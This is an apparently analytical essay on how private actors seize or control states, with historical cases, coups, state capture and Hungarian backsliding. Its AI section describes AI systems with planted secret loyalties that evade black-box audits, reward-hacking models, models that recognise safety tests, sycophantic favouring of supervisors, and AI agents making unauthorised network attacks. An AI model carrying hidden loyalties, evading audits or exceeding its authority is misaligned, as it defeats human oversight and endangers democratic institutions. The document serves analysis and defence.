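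The group had been taking money from Mosul for years before it captured the city. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, began building extortion networks in 2005, according to the risk consultancy S-RM. It demanded protection fees from large and small businesses in cities such as Mosul, and threatened to bomb, kidnap or murder those who did not pay. The group therefore had a crude tax system while the Iraqi state still governed Mosul, and capturing the city allowed it to collect openly.

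Islamic State then had to present these demands as something other than extortion. Legal scholar Revkin (2015) argues that taxation without a legal basis is indistinguishable from extortion, and that the group provided a basis by choosing what suited it from ambiguous religious guidance on taxes. Her working paper *Does the Islamic State Have a "Social Contract"?* identifies the group's legal system as the main place where it defined and enforced what it claimed to offer its "citizens". Their cooperation depended closely on whether they thought its institutions were legitimate. Revkin and Ahram (2020) examine the same bargain from both sides, using official documents, social media posts and interviews with members and civilians.

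S-RM reports an estimate that 60% of Islamic State's daily revenue came from extortion, taxation and ransoms by late 2014, when more than eight million people lived in its territory in Iraq and Syria. The share from regular taxes must have been lower, since this figure includes kidnapping and extortion. The estimate is also rough, and the group's income was changing quickly at the time.

When oil prices fell sharply that autumn, Islamic State added new taxes in Syria's oil-producing regions rather than looting more, according to Civil War Paths' *Armed Group Funding and Adaptation*. Taxes had previously been low and similar in districts with and without oil. The group's reasons are uncertain because it made these decisions in secret, but its response is what Olson would expect of a bandit who plans to stay.

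Islamic State controlled Mosul for more than three years (Revkin 2021, *Competitive Governance and Displacement Decisions Under Rebel Rule*). Iraqi forces retook the city in July 2017 with the help of an American-led coalition, and by the following spring the group had lost nearly all its territory.

Islamic State gained a working administration within weeks by taking over an existing one, whereas the East India Company had been in India for more than 150 years before it acquired one on that scale. But for much of that time, the Company was protected by grants from the powers that might have destroyed it. Islamic State had no such protection, and the tax offices it captured did little to help it withstand a coalition of foreign armies.

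### Gangs in Medellín

Medellín is well governed, and its gangs have not taken over any part of the state. The city has 2.6 million people, a professional bureaucracy, ample tax revenue and about as many police officers per head as Los Angeles. Yet almost every low- or middle-income neighbourhood has one of the city's roughly 350 gangs, known as combos, operating in it. A typical combo controls a few blocks, pays 15 to 40 permanent members, and makes most of its money selling drugs.

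Most combos also do some governing. They stop fights, punish thieves, settle quarrels between neighbours and collect debts. Many charge for this, and the median payment is about $1 a week for a household and $2 for a business. In neighbourhoods with such fees, a quarter of businesses and a tenth of residents say they pay them. Combos almost never provide roads or rubbish collection, which they leave to the city.

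For *Gang rule* (2024), Blattman, Duncan and colleagues interviewed 140 members of 79 criminal groups. Several leaders said they governed partly to protect their drug sales. Police have less reason to enter a quiet neighbourhood, and residents who feel well treated are less likely to inform. The study found reasons to doubt the usual explanation, that gangs fill a gap left by a weak state and better policing should therefore drive them out.

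The researchers turned this into a model. Suppose that a gang supplies an amount *g* of protection and the state supplies an amount *s*. Residents will pay a price p = a − βg − γs, which falls as either of them supplies more. If each unit costs the gang *c* and protection is its only business, it chooses *g* to maximise (p − c)g. Its best response to a small increase in *s* is then:

dg/ds = −γ / 2β

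This is negative, so more state protection means less gang protection. Now suppose the gang also has a drug trade worth π if nobody disturbs it, and that governing helps it to keep a larger share of π. The response becomes:

dg/ds = (λπ − γ) / (2β − δπ)

An extra unit of governing helps protect the drug trade, and λ measures how much that protection increases when the state is more active. The term δ measures how the protection from each extra unit changes as the gang governs more. The researchers expect it to fall, which makes δ negative and the denominator positive. The gang will then govern *more* as the state comes closer if λπ is greater than γ, which requires a valuable drug trade. Where the state is already much stronger than the gang, λ is negative and the gang has little reason to compete. This would explain why combos do not govern Medellín's rich neighbourhoods.

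To test the model, Blattman and colleagues used Medellín's 1987 division of its 6 districts into 16, which created 13 new internal borders. Police and dispute-resolution services are organised by district, so some blocks now depended on a headquarters further away while blocks just across the border did not. The difference mattered more as the city spent more on security. Between the mid-1980s and 2017, the number of police officers rose from 1.4 to 3.6 per thousand residents, and the civilian security budget from about $2 to more than $50 per resident, adjusted for inflation.

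In 2019 the researchers asked nearly 7,000 residents and businesses how often the state and the combo responded to 17 kinds of dispute and disorder, and scored the answers from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The state averaged 0.41 and the combos 0.34, but in 31% of neighbourhoods the combo was more responsive. The researchers then compared pairs of nearby blocks on opposite sides of the new borders.

In the typical pair, the border change put one block about 400 metres closer to the state's headquarters than the other. The closer block had about 24% more gang governance, and its residents rated the gang about 18% easier to reach. State governance was also about 11% higher there, but the difference was not statistically significant.

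The effect was larger where drug sales were likely to become more profitable, as the model predicts. The researchers estimated this expected profitability using older data on each area. Where it was average, being 100 metres closer to the state raised the gang's score by 0.017. Their estimates imply an increase of 0.037 where it was two standard deviations above average, and almost no change where it was two standard deviations below.

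The researchers had no block-level record of gangs before 1987, so they had to assume that the city did not draw its borders around gang territory. They also found no evidence that governing earned the combos loyalty, although the leaders had told them it did. Near profitable drug markets, residents of blocks closer to the state thought less of both the gang and the state.

An experiment in Medellin points in the same direction. J-PAL's *Contesting Criminal Gang Governance in Medellin* lists a sample of eighty neighbourhood units. The city intensified its services in some of them for two years, and an earlier version of the paper by Blattman and colleagues reports no decrease in gang rule.

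Criminal groups govern elsewhere in Latin America too. In a 2020 survey of 18 countries, 14% of respondents said that local criminal groups kept order or reduced crime (Uribe et al., 2025, *Criminal Governance in Latin America*). This implies that 77 to 101 million people live with criminal governance, or 67 to 90 million after the researchers adjusted for groups that the survey may have missed or overcounted. The question was ambiguous because it asked about the respondent's "municipality or neighborhood", but the researchers think people were more likely to under-report gang rule than to invent it. In places with criminal groups, those groups were more likely to govern where the state was more present, but economic development could explain this correlation by causing both.

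The earlier theories suggested that a private ruler would do best where the state is weak. The gangs show that private armed organisations can also last for decades inside a capable state, but they do so by limiting their ambitions. They do not try to overthrow the government, and *Conceptualizing Criminal Governance* (Lessing, 2020) points out that people under criminal governance may still vote, pay taxes and inform on a gang that abuses them. Even a combo with a dozen members for every police officer on duty avoids murders and gang wars, because these would bring in specialised police units that it can't intimidate or bribe. Someone who wanted to control a whole country could not avoid the state's attention in this way.

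### Comparing the cases

| | East India Company | Islamic State in Mosul | Medellín gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | Army and forts; later a revenue board and courts | Fighting force, extortion network and legal system | Small armed staffs that keep order and collect fees |
| Took over | Bengal's Mughal tax administration | The city's offices, records and staff | Nothing |
| Borrowed from a state | English charter and monopoly, Mughal grants, a bailout | No willing support | Public services that the city provides |
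| How it ended | Parliament asserted control from 1773; direct British rule in 1858 | Military defeat in 2017 | Still operating |

The East India Company and Islamic State both governed large populations, and both took over an existing administration instead of building one. The gangs built everything themselves but do only a small part of what a government does. This suggests that force has been easier to build privately than administration. But three cases can't establish a rule, and all of them relied on human recruits. Islamic State needed people who already knew how to run a city. The Company depended on officials who ignored its orders and soldiers who eventually mutinied. An owner of capable AI systems might not need Mosul's clerks or Bengal's tax collectors, but would still need the information in their files.

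If the East India Company's army had followed every order from London, Parliament could have controlled India sooner by controlling the Company's directors. Similarly, machines that obey perfectly would make their owner less likely to face a mutiny, but they would not protect him from anyone who could arrest him.

These organisations also lasted long enough to leave records, and most attempts at private rule probably did not. Phillips and Sharman report that the French, Portuguese and Danish monarchies tried to copy the company-state and failed. Few insurgents get as far as Islamic State did. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at West Point, the American military academy, finds that 43% of the terrorist groups that fully ceased activity became political parties, and another 40% ended because their key members were killed or captured. The comparison leaves out both failed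 takeovers and failed attempts to build, so it can show what successful rulers used but not which route was more likely to succeed.

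## Seizing a state by force with AI

Islamic State had to rout an army before it could use Mosul's offices and files. Someone who stages a coup hopes to take a whole state without a battle by turning part of it against the rest. So far, this has meant winning over soldiers. Forethought describes three ways that AI weapons already in service could make this unnecessary: they could obey one leader, have secret loyalties or be hacked.

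### How a coup turns a state against itself

*Coup d'État* (Luttwak 2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, defines a coup as the infiltration of a small but critical part of the state apparatus, which the plotters then use to end the government's control over the rest. The plotters don't lead a crowd, as revolutionaries do, and they usually have no army of their own, so their power has to come from the state. Luttwak regards guns as an aid to persuasion. A coup rarely succeeds if the plotters use them much, and it fails completely if it turns into a civil war.

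Outsiders can seize a modern state because its bureaucracy is separate from the politicians who direct it. Where officials are tied to the ruler personally, only an insider can overthrow him, usually by capturing or killing him. Permanent civil servants and soldiers follow a chain of command, and they will normally carry out any order that comes from the right office. Plotters who take that office can therefore direct people they have never met. Luttwak compares the state apparatus to a machine. The plotters use some of its parts to seize the controls, which are useful afterwards only if the rest of the machine still responds.

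A coup also needs a political centre to seize. In the Hungarian Revolution of 1956, the rebels quickly gained the army, the police and the radio, but the old government had depended mainly on the Soviet army, which took its orders from Moscow. In the Congolese province of Katanga in the early 1960s, the mining company Union Minière financed a breakaway government that had combat jets, artillery and mercenaries. Seizing the national capital would not have given a plotter control of Katanga. By this account, a coup requires an existing, fairly centralised state as its instrument.

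Luttwak thinks coups are very difficult in the most advanced countries, where officials use their own judgement about which orders are proper. He says plotters could carry out a coup in the United Kingdom, but the public and the bureaucracy would soon act to restore a legitimate government. In a poor country where few people take part in politics, junior officials tend to obey whoever occupies district headquarters and can pay their salaries. A long economic crisis, a failed war or chronic political instability can temporarily remove rich countries' protection. His example is France in 1958, where Charles de Gaulle returned to power on his own terms after two decades of war and a succession of short-lived governments, with the army in Algeria close to drastic action.

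### Why soldiers join or stay out

Plotters who have infiltrated part of the army still face the rest of it. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power* (2014), treats this as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. He uses 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. His case studies come mainly from Ghana. According to a review by Sutton, he and his associates also interviewed bystanders there.

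The numbers in this simple example of the game are only illustrative. They measure how good or bad each outcome is for one soldier.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier joins | 2 | −4 |
| Soldier opposes it | −2 | 0 |

Let p be the soldier's estimate of the coup's chance of success. On average, joining is worth 2p − 4(1 − p), or 6p − 4, and opposing is worth −2p. Joining is better if 6p − 4 > −2p, which means p is greater than one half.

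If soldiers back whichever side they expect to win, their opinion of the government doesn't affect their choice. If they all put the coup's chance of success at 45%, they all oppose it and it fails. If a convincing broadcast raises their estimate to 55%, they all join and it succeeds. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won.

A government can make joining a coup less attractive by punishing failed plotters more harshly. If a soldier loses 12 points instead of 4 by joining a failed coup, he needs to be more than 75% sure of success before he joins. Conscience can have a stronger effect. If keeping his oath is worth 4 points to him whether the coup succeeds or fails, he will join only if the probability of success is greater than 100%, which is impossible. Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions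 and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

A coup leader's rank matters because it changes what others expect. A general can send orders down the chain of command to thousands of troops, some of whom may not know they are taking part in a coup. A major may command fighting units directly but has to convince officers elsewhere. Singh finds that attempts led by the most senior officers succeed most often, and attempts from the lowest ranks least often.

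About half of all coup attempts succeed. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that this rate depends mostly on how much risk plotters will accept, and little on the governments they attack, because plotters act as soon as the odds justify the risk of execution. If he is right, AI that helped plotters might lead to more attempts without raising the success rate. In his model, a faction's influence depends on its arms, its command and its closeness to the centre of power, and extra members add nothing. A small automated force near the centre of power could therefore matter more than a large one far from the capital.

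### Weapons that obey one person

A leader who has replaced soldiers with obedient machines does not need soldiers' support to seize power. He does need a state that has already automated much of its fighting force and a command structure that puts his orders first. Forethought imagines a military buying robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. Their developers train them to follow both him and the law without making clear which comes first, and in some circumstances the robots will carry out his illegal orders.

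Obedient robots also weaken the defence against coups that Luttwak considers most valuable, spying on one's own forces. Human plotters have to negotiate over roles and posts, and informers can overhear them. A leader whose robots obey him has no such negotiations for informers to overhear. An advanced country that replaced soldiers who judge their orders with machines that don't would lose one of its protections against coups.

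The leader still depends on the state, which bought the robots and keeps them armed and repaired. Presidents and generals could therefore take this route, because they have a recognised place in the chain of command, but a company executive could not. Even a president could lose control of the robots on leaving office, if they are trained to obey whoever holds the office and not him personally.

A foreign supplier could also have a veto. Luttwak observes that a country that buys jet fighters has to stay friendly with one of the six countries that make them, or it will stop receiving spare parts. After 1955 Egypt went from buying Soviet-bloc arms to letting Moscow supervise its army's training and influence the choice of senior officers. A ruler whose robots ran on another country's AI could become similarly dependent.

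Because the loyalty is open, legislators, judges and engineers have a chance to object before the weapons enter service. The attempt itself could also fail if the robots judged the order illegal or if enough of the armed forces were outside the leader's control. Forethought recommends that orders to military AI pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, perhaps with a judicial veto. It also recommends that the systems follow the law, but acknowledges that this is hard to specify for a constitutional crisis in which authorities disagree about what is legal.

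Rulers have long divided their forces so that no one commander can seize power. But divided forces fight badly, and Luttwak partly blames this division for the defeats of Arab armies. In 1977 South Korea merged three military security agencies into one command, because the United States wanted a better-coordinated response to North Korean raids. Two years later an assassin killed the president, and Chun Doo Hwan, the general who led the merged command, used it to seize power. A military that is automating in a hurry would also have reason to prefer a single command, because it is easier to coordinate.

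Some evidence suggests that AI systems may favour a superior even if nobody trains them to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models that reported to a company's chief executive, and found that they served the executive's personal incentives. The paper calls this "structural sycophancy", where a model acts on its supervisor's interests even at the organisation's expense. Favouring a boss in a business decision is very different from obeying an order to close a parliament. But if models favour whoever supervises them, vague instructions about conflicting orders become more dangerous.

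### Loyalties planted before the military buys

Someone outside the chain of command could gain the same obedience by planting a secret loyalty during the training of a model that the military later uses, or of one that designs its weapons. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive of a leading AI company. Once AI systems do the company's research, he could have them make the next generation loyal to him without any employee knowing, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors.

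In one of its scenarios, the head of a government AI project makes every system the project builds secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this because no other organisation has AI as capable as his. The armed forces then deploy drones and tanks that are loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, combat robots surround the White House.

A plotter who hides a flaw in the software of military AI systems needs neither accomplices in the army nor any claim to command it. But the flaw gives him no force until the state buys the systems, arms them and stations them within reach of the government.

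AI companies have already automated enough of their research to make the first step of this scenario more plausible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. It calculates that people see roughly one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. Humans still set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model. The report is mainly about AI agents that pursue goals of their own, but so little human review could also help an executive hide what he had told the agents to do.

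Kwon and colleagues propose a research programme on secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* and summarise it in *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. These loyalties vary in what activates them, from a single password to the model's constant search for opportunities. They also vary in what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it predicts will help most. A military system that waited for an order from the person it secretly served would need only a narrow trigger, but it would then have to act flexibly.

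Researchers have built simple versions of secretly loyal AI models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three fairly small language models to encourage harmful acts in favour of a particular politician, but only in certain circumstances. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it, and in no more than 2.5% of similar ones that should not. The models otherwise behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

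Lamerton and Roger then audited the models from the outside, by questioning them and running automated tests. When the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, the standard techniques never detected the loyalty, even if the auditor knew the circumstances that activated it. When the auditor knew which politician it was, no technique succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Inspecting the training data worked better. An AI monitor identified the harmful examples even when they made up a small part of the data, though it became less precise as their share fell.

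These results show that a narrow loyalty can survive ordinary testing, but they don't show that anyone could plant one in an army. The models only produced text, and their loyalty failed to appear about 30% of the time. A plotter with one chance to seize a capital would want a more reliable loyalty, and he couldn't test it on deployed weapons without risking discovery. Kwon and colleagues say it is an open question whether current methods can create broader loyalties, in which the model decides when and how to act.

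Tests on larger models have given mixed results. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes Hacker-Opus, a model that researchers trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. It joined in every simulated version of several recent cyberattacks, yet the paper reports that normal behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong. Hacker-Opus was not loyal to a person, but an auditor looking for a planted loyalty could face the same difficulty. By contrast, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no sabotage when it placed three earlier Anthropic models in realistic AI research settings. However, the models could recognise some of the safety tests, and the institute was not looking for hidden loyalties.

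The public has already used an AI model with an undisclosed preference for one person's views. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. Outsiders noticed the behaviour because it was visible in ordinary use, and a competent plotter would try to hide it.

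Kwon and colleagues find gaps in every existing layer of defence against secret loyalties in AI models. Harmless-looking training data can pass on hidden traits. Models may detect that they are being tested. Methods for examining a model's internal workings may not distinguish loyalty to a person from ordinary knowledge about them. Monitoring a model in use could confine it to subtle, low-stakes actions, but someone with access to the training process might corrupt the monitor too. But a secret loyalty must benefit somebody, so defenders can list the likely beneficiaries and compare how a model treats each of them with how it treats similar people.

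The threat also depends on who plants the secret loyalty. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on defending against backdoors and secret loyalties, describes insiders as limited to their own access and expertise. That description fits a disgruntled engineer better than a chief executive, who can direct the whole company and its AI workforce. Foreign governments could also plant loyalties. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several governments will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

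The proposed safeguards therefore apply to executives as well as staff. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of changes to it. Kwon and colleagues want companies to trust nobody by default when controlling access to training. They also want governments to buy AI from several suppliers and get their testing tools from someone other than those suppliers. Buying from several suppliers will be hard if one company is so far ahead that the others' systems are no use to an army.

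### Hacking forces already in service

A plotter with no authority over military AI and no role in training it might still hack into it. To seize a state this way, he would need much better cyber capabilities than its defenders, and the armed forces would have to rely heavily on autonomous systems. He would also have to compromise many of these systems at once. Forethought thinks this could be possible if one company's AI had designed most of them, because they might share weaknesses.

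In its example, a president and a few officials keep the most advanced cyber capabilities to themselves. When the legislature opposes the president, he disables some of the military's robots and uses the rest to impose martial law. He does this without the cooperation of the robots or their designers. He depends on the state's equipment more than any other plotter does, because he has to capture it in working order.

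Hacking could also influence human soldiers. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers hack an AI system that most of the military consults for advice, and make it tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. In the game above, this would raise every soldier's estimate of p at the same time, as a radio announcement might once have done. This method doesn't require autonomous weapons, but it does require the army to trust the AI system.

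A coup by hacking is probably the most fragile of the three. Different units may run different software, and operators may be able to disconnect or switch off their machines. The plotter must also keep control while the military's engineers try to take it back, and he can't disable too much of the apparatus because he needs it to work after the coup. Forethought's main safeguard is to use the strongest AI cyber capabilities to find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before those systems become widespread, with several people monitoring the work. Buying from different companies would help here too, by making a common weakness less likely.

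AI systems have already carried out unauthorised attacks on real computer networks. Pistillo and colleagues refer to AI agents' attempts to hack government websites and private companies. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents involving its own models. Its first search missed one from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These cases make a large gap between attackers and defenders easier to imagine and show that a developer can take months to learn what its systems have done. But none involved taking control of weapons, and breaking into a company's network falls far short of seizing an army and keeping control of it.

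### What armies have automated so far

In April 2025, Forethought judged that military AI was neither autonomous enough nor widespread enough for anyone to stage a coup by hacking it. Forethought said that existing systems only followed instructions and that their human operators were responsible for staying within the law.

Armed forces have since adopted more AI, mostly as software that people use. According to Kwon and colleagues, frontier models now serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support targeting in real operations. A secret loyalty in such a model could distort advice or intelligence, but occupying a ministry would still take soldiers, or robots that could replace them. An attack through a trusted AI adviser is therefore closer to feasible than a coup carried out by robots.

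### Vetting, democratic loyalty and partial automation

Armies test equipment before they rely on it, and they would probably test robot soldiers with unusual care. This is a good reason to doubt that a rogue engineer or a clumsy foreign agent could plant a lasting loyalty in them. Testing is less likely to stop the head of a dominant AI company. Forethought points out that he could corrupt the company's internal systems long before the military began its checks, and that those systems could then try hard to pass them. The company might also be the only organisation with enough expertise to do the vetting. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that the military should insist on seeing the training data, but an executive who controlled the records might be able to choose what it saw.

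Mature democracies almost never have coups, or even attempted ones, but their armies have so far relied on human soldiers. If Forethought is right that democracies are safe because soldiers are loyal and trust each other to be, replacing the soldiers with AI would remove that protection. Officials and the public could still resist after a coup, as Luttwak expected, but automation might weaken that resistance too. AI could also bring about some of the conditions that he thought made rich countries vulnerable, such as mass unemployment. A leader who had already removed the courts' and the legislature's checks on his power would meet less opposition when he demanded weapons that would obey him.

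Automation will probably also be gradual, so many soldiers would still be able to refuse. Forethought replies that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, as long as they could stop the others from intervening. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten battalions are near the capital and a coup succeeds if at least six take part. Each human battalion has a 20% chance of joining, whatever the others do, and automated battalions always obey the plotter.

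| Automated battalions | Human battalions he still needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 34% |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 67% |
| 6 | none | 100% |

A soldier with the payoffs in the earlier table would oppose the coup if four battalions were automated, because its chance of success would be below one half. If five were automated, he and every other self-interested soldier would do better to join, so automating half the army could be enough to bring over the rest.

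The example favors the plotter. It assumes that the battalions that don't join will stay in barracks, when they might attack the robots or cut off their power and ammunition. It also leaves out the oath, which would keep some soldiers loyal whatever the odds. But it shows that soldiers who merely refuse to take part may not be enough to stop a coup. Luttwak says that a coup needs most people only to do nothing. Forethought proposes that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. How much is enough would depend on how many of the remaining soldiers were prepared to fight.

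## Gaining control of a state through office, money and influence

Coups are rare in rich democracies, but someone can take over a state without one. An elected leader can remove the checks on his office one at a time, and a company can pay or persuade officials to write the rules it wants. Neither method needs soldiers to take sides, but both depend on a working state, because an office or a favourable law is worth having only if people follow the office-holder's orders or obey the law.

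### Buying the rules

In the 1990s the countries of the former Soviet bloc were selling state industries while rewriting their laws. Many economists worried about officials who extorted bribes from businesses. In 2000 the World Bank published Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann's *Seize the state, seize the day*, a paper on the reverse problem of businesses controlling officials.

The paper distinguishes state capture from influence and administrative corruption. In *state capture*, a firm secretly pays officials to shape laws, decrees or regulations. A firm with *influence* shapes the same rules without paying, because it is large or has old ties to the government. In *administrative corruption*, a firm pays officials to bend existing rules, as when a customs officer takes money to let a shipment through. Capture differs from administrative corruption in whether the payment changes the law or only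 its application, regardless of the amount. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later testimony to a South African inquiry, therefore classifies even a large payment to exempt a big company from a regulation as administrative corruption.

The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development surveyed nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries in 1999 to measure state capture. Interviewers asked managers and owners whether six kinds of corruption had affected their business: the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees, criminal judgments and commercial judgments, the misuse of central bank funds, and illegal payments to political parties. On average across the six, 41% of firms in Azerbaijan reported a significant effect, compared with 32% in Russia and 7% in Hungary.

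Belarus and Uzbekistan also scored low, at 8% and 6%, although neither had reformed much. Hellman and colleagues suggest that the state in both countries was so much stronger than private business that firms had little chance of capturing it.

The survey also identified "captor" firms, which had themselves paid officials to shape the rules. They made up about 9% of firms in the average country. The table compares their sales growth over the previous three years with that of other firms.

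| | Captor firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| High-capture countries | 31.1% | 8.3% |
| Low-capture countries | 13.0% | 20.9% |

The gap in high-capture countries is too large to be easily explained by chance, but the one in low-capture countries is not. Hellman and colleagues then allowed for differences between countries and for each firm's size, sector, origins and record of innovation. Let *c* be the share of firms in a country that capture had affected. They estimate that a captor firm's growth differed from that of a similar firm by this many percentage points:

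−23.2 + 119.9*c*

A captor firm would have grown as much as a similar firm where *c* was about 0.19. In Russia, where *c* was 0.32, it would have grown about 15 points more, and in Hungary about 15 points less. Paying officials therefore seems to have helped a firm only where enough of them were willing to take the money.

Fast-growing firms might simply have attracted officials who wanted money. To check this, the researchers used each firm's age and how insecure its property had been three years earlier to predict whether it was a captor, and found similar effects. This is some evidence that capture caused the growth, but a firm's age could affect its growth in other ways. The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Hellman and Kaufmann testified that captor firms in high-capture countries grew "more than twice as fast" as others, but the table implies they grew nearly four times as fast.

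Captor firms were often new private companies with insecure property and poor access to officials, paying for protection that the state should have given everyone. Firms with influence were usually large, state-owned and secure, and they grew faster than average. Of the 343 firms that had influence or paid for capture, only 21 did both. A leading AI company, with government contracts and easy access to ministers, looks more like the firms with influence, so it may not need to bribe anyone. But the survey covered mostly small and medium-sized businesses and included few of the very rich "oligarchs" who would be the closest comparison.

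Later writers have widened the concept of state capture. Dávid-Barrett describes narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions that make public policy. Ismail (2025) reports that capture now generally means collusion between the executive and a few wealthy businesspeople. One of the concept's originators, writing for R4D, adds that capture can be legal, because captors can have the law changed to permit what they do. The same writer says researchers now treat political leaders and parties as possible captors too.

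Under either definition, a captor needs the state as an instrument. A monopoly granted by law is useless unless courts and police keep competitors out. Buying a law also gives the buyer much less power than commanding the state would, because the officials who sold it stay in office and may sell to a rival next year. Captor firms in high-capture countries seem to have understood this, since they expected to grow only slightly faster than other firms over the following three years.

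### How AI companies influence their regulators

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 ways AI companies and governments undermine regulation. It groups them into five categories: direct influence on policy, such as lobbying and political donations; conflicts of interest, such as officials who move to the companies they regulated; market power; evasion of the law; and influence over research and public debate.

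The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over debate and evasion of the law, in which companies ignored privacy, copyright, labour or competition rules or interpreted them in contentious ways. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape.

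Little of this is state capture by Hellman's original definition. Lobbying and publicity are closer to influence, and bribery is only one of the 27 mechanisms. A company that ignores a privacy law hasn't changed the law. If it ignores the law openly and nobody stops it, it is closer to bypassing the state than to taking it over.

The counts also depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that experts had assembled on regulation and capture, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters ones. Press reports probably undercount lobbying and other methods that happen out of public view, because private meetings rarely make the news, whereas lawsuits and public statements do.

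Classifying the articles took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each one independently, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which doesn't show that another team would agree with the result. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms change what regulators do. The study is better evidence of the range of methods in use than of how well they work.

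Some of the links it records between companies and officials are close. The articles described ten cases of people moving between government and industry in the United States, Britain and France, and in four of them an official kept a stake in a company while in office. Such a link can give a company a friendly decision-maker, but the company still depends on that person staying in office and staying friendly.

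### Removing the checks from inside

A country where businesses have little control over the state can still lose its checks on power to its own government. Hungary, which scored well on business capture in 1999, is one of the best-documented cases of democratic backsliding. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small ally won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution.

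The new majority began with the Constitutional Court. It changed the nomination rules so that it could choose judges without the opposition's consent, restricted the court's power to review tax and budget laws, and enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. In 2011 parliament passed a new constitution without the opposition's votes. It also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced out more than 200 of them.

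The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in November 2012 that this sudden change was unlawful age discrimination. Hungary amended the law, but many of the judges took compensation instead of returning, and replacements had already filled senior posts. The government had also redrawn the constituencies and rewritten the electoral rules. In 2014 Fidesz won about 45% of the vote, eight points less than in the previous election, and still took two-thirds of the seats.

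Orbán's government used no soldiers and passed a law for nearly every step. Each change made the next harder to stop. A government that gains control this way depends on the existing state even more than a coup plotter does, because it needs courts, ministries and election offices to keep treating its laws as valid.

Gaining control of a state through office also requires people. Orbán needed members of parliament who voted together, lawyers to draft hundreds of laws, and candidates willing to replace judges. He also had to keep winning elections. A disciplined party gave him most of this without any AI, so AI is not necessary for democratic backsliding. AI might matter more to a leader whose party or officials were less reliable.

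### Whether the apparatus obeys its new master

Gaining office would achieve little if the officials below refused to cooperate. Karl Marx thought they would refuse for some purposes. He wrote *The Civil War in France* in 1871, just after the French army had crushed the Paris Commune, a revolutionary city government that lasted about two months. He concluded that workers could not simply take over the existing state machinery and use it for their own ends, because its army, police, courts and bureaucracy had developed to keep other classes in power. He praised the Commune for replacing the standing army with armed citizens and for making officials elected, easy to dismiss and paid no more than workers.

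Lenin turned this into a programme in *The State and Revolution*, which he wrote in 1917 shortly before taking power in Russia. He argued that a revolution must smash the old state machine and could manage without its officials, because capitalism had reduced most administration to recording, filing and checking, which any literate person could do.

When the Bolsheviks seized power in the autumn of 1917, many civil servants went on strike and the State Bank refused to hand over money. Marx had been right to expect resistance, but Lenin had been too optimistic about governing without the old officials. His government soon employed many of the people who had served the tsar, and in 1922 he complained that its apparatus was still largely the old one.

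Weber expected much less resistance. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he argued that a trained bureaucracy works for anyone who gains control of it. An occupying army usually has to replace only the top officials, because the rest have careers to protect and routines to follow, and both the occupier and the population need them to keep working. France had changed regimes repeatedly since Napoleon while keeping much the same administration.

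Weber, however, thought that someone could hold the top office without controlling the state. A politician is an amateur compared with trained officials, who can keep what they know to themselves. Even an absolute monarch depends on them for information.

These views conflict less if they apply to different kinds of orders. Officials who would collect taxes for almost any government may still refuse to help one that threatens their own class or breaks the constitution. A new ruler can therefore expect officials to carry out routine business, but he cannot count on them to follow the orders his opponents would most want to stop.

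Replacing officials with AI would weaken Marx's objection, because class loyalties belong to the officials. A ruler could dismiss them and keep their registers, legal powers and payment systems. Lenin wanted to simplify administrative work so that ordinary citizens could share it and dismiss whoever did it badly, but AI could simplify it in a way that lets one person direct all of it.

In Weber's account, officials obey partly because they want salaries and careers. An AI system needs neither, so control of it could pass to a new ruler even more smoothly. It could also explain to an amateur politician what his experts had been keeping from him. But he would then depend on the people who train and maintain the system, who might know more about it than he does. If they had given it a secret loyalty, Marx's warning would apply again, because the new ruler would have taken over a system built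 to serve someone else.

### What AI adds to an office-holder's power

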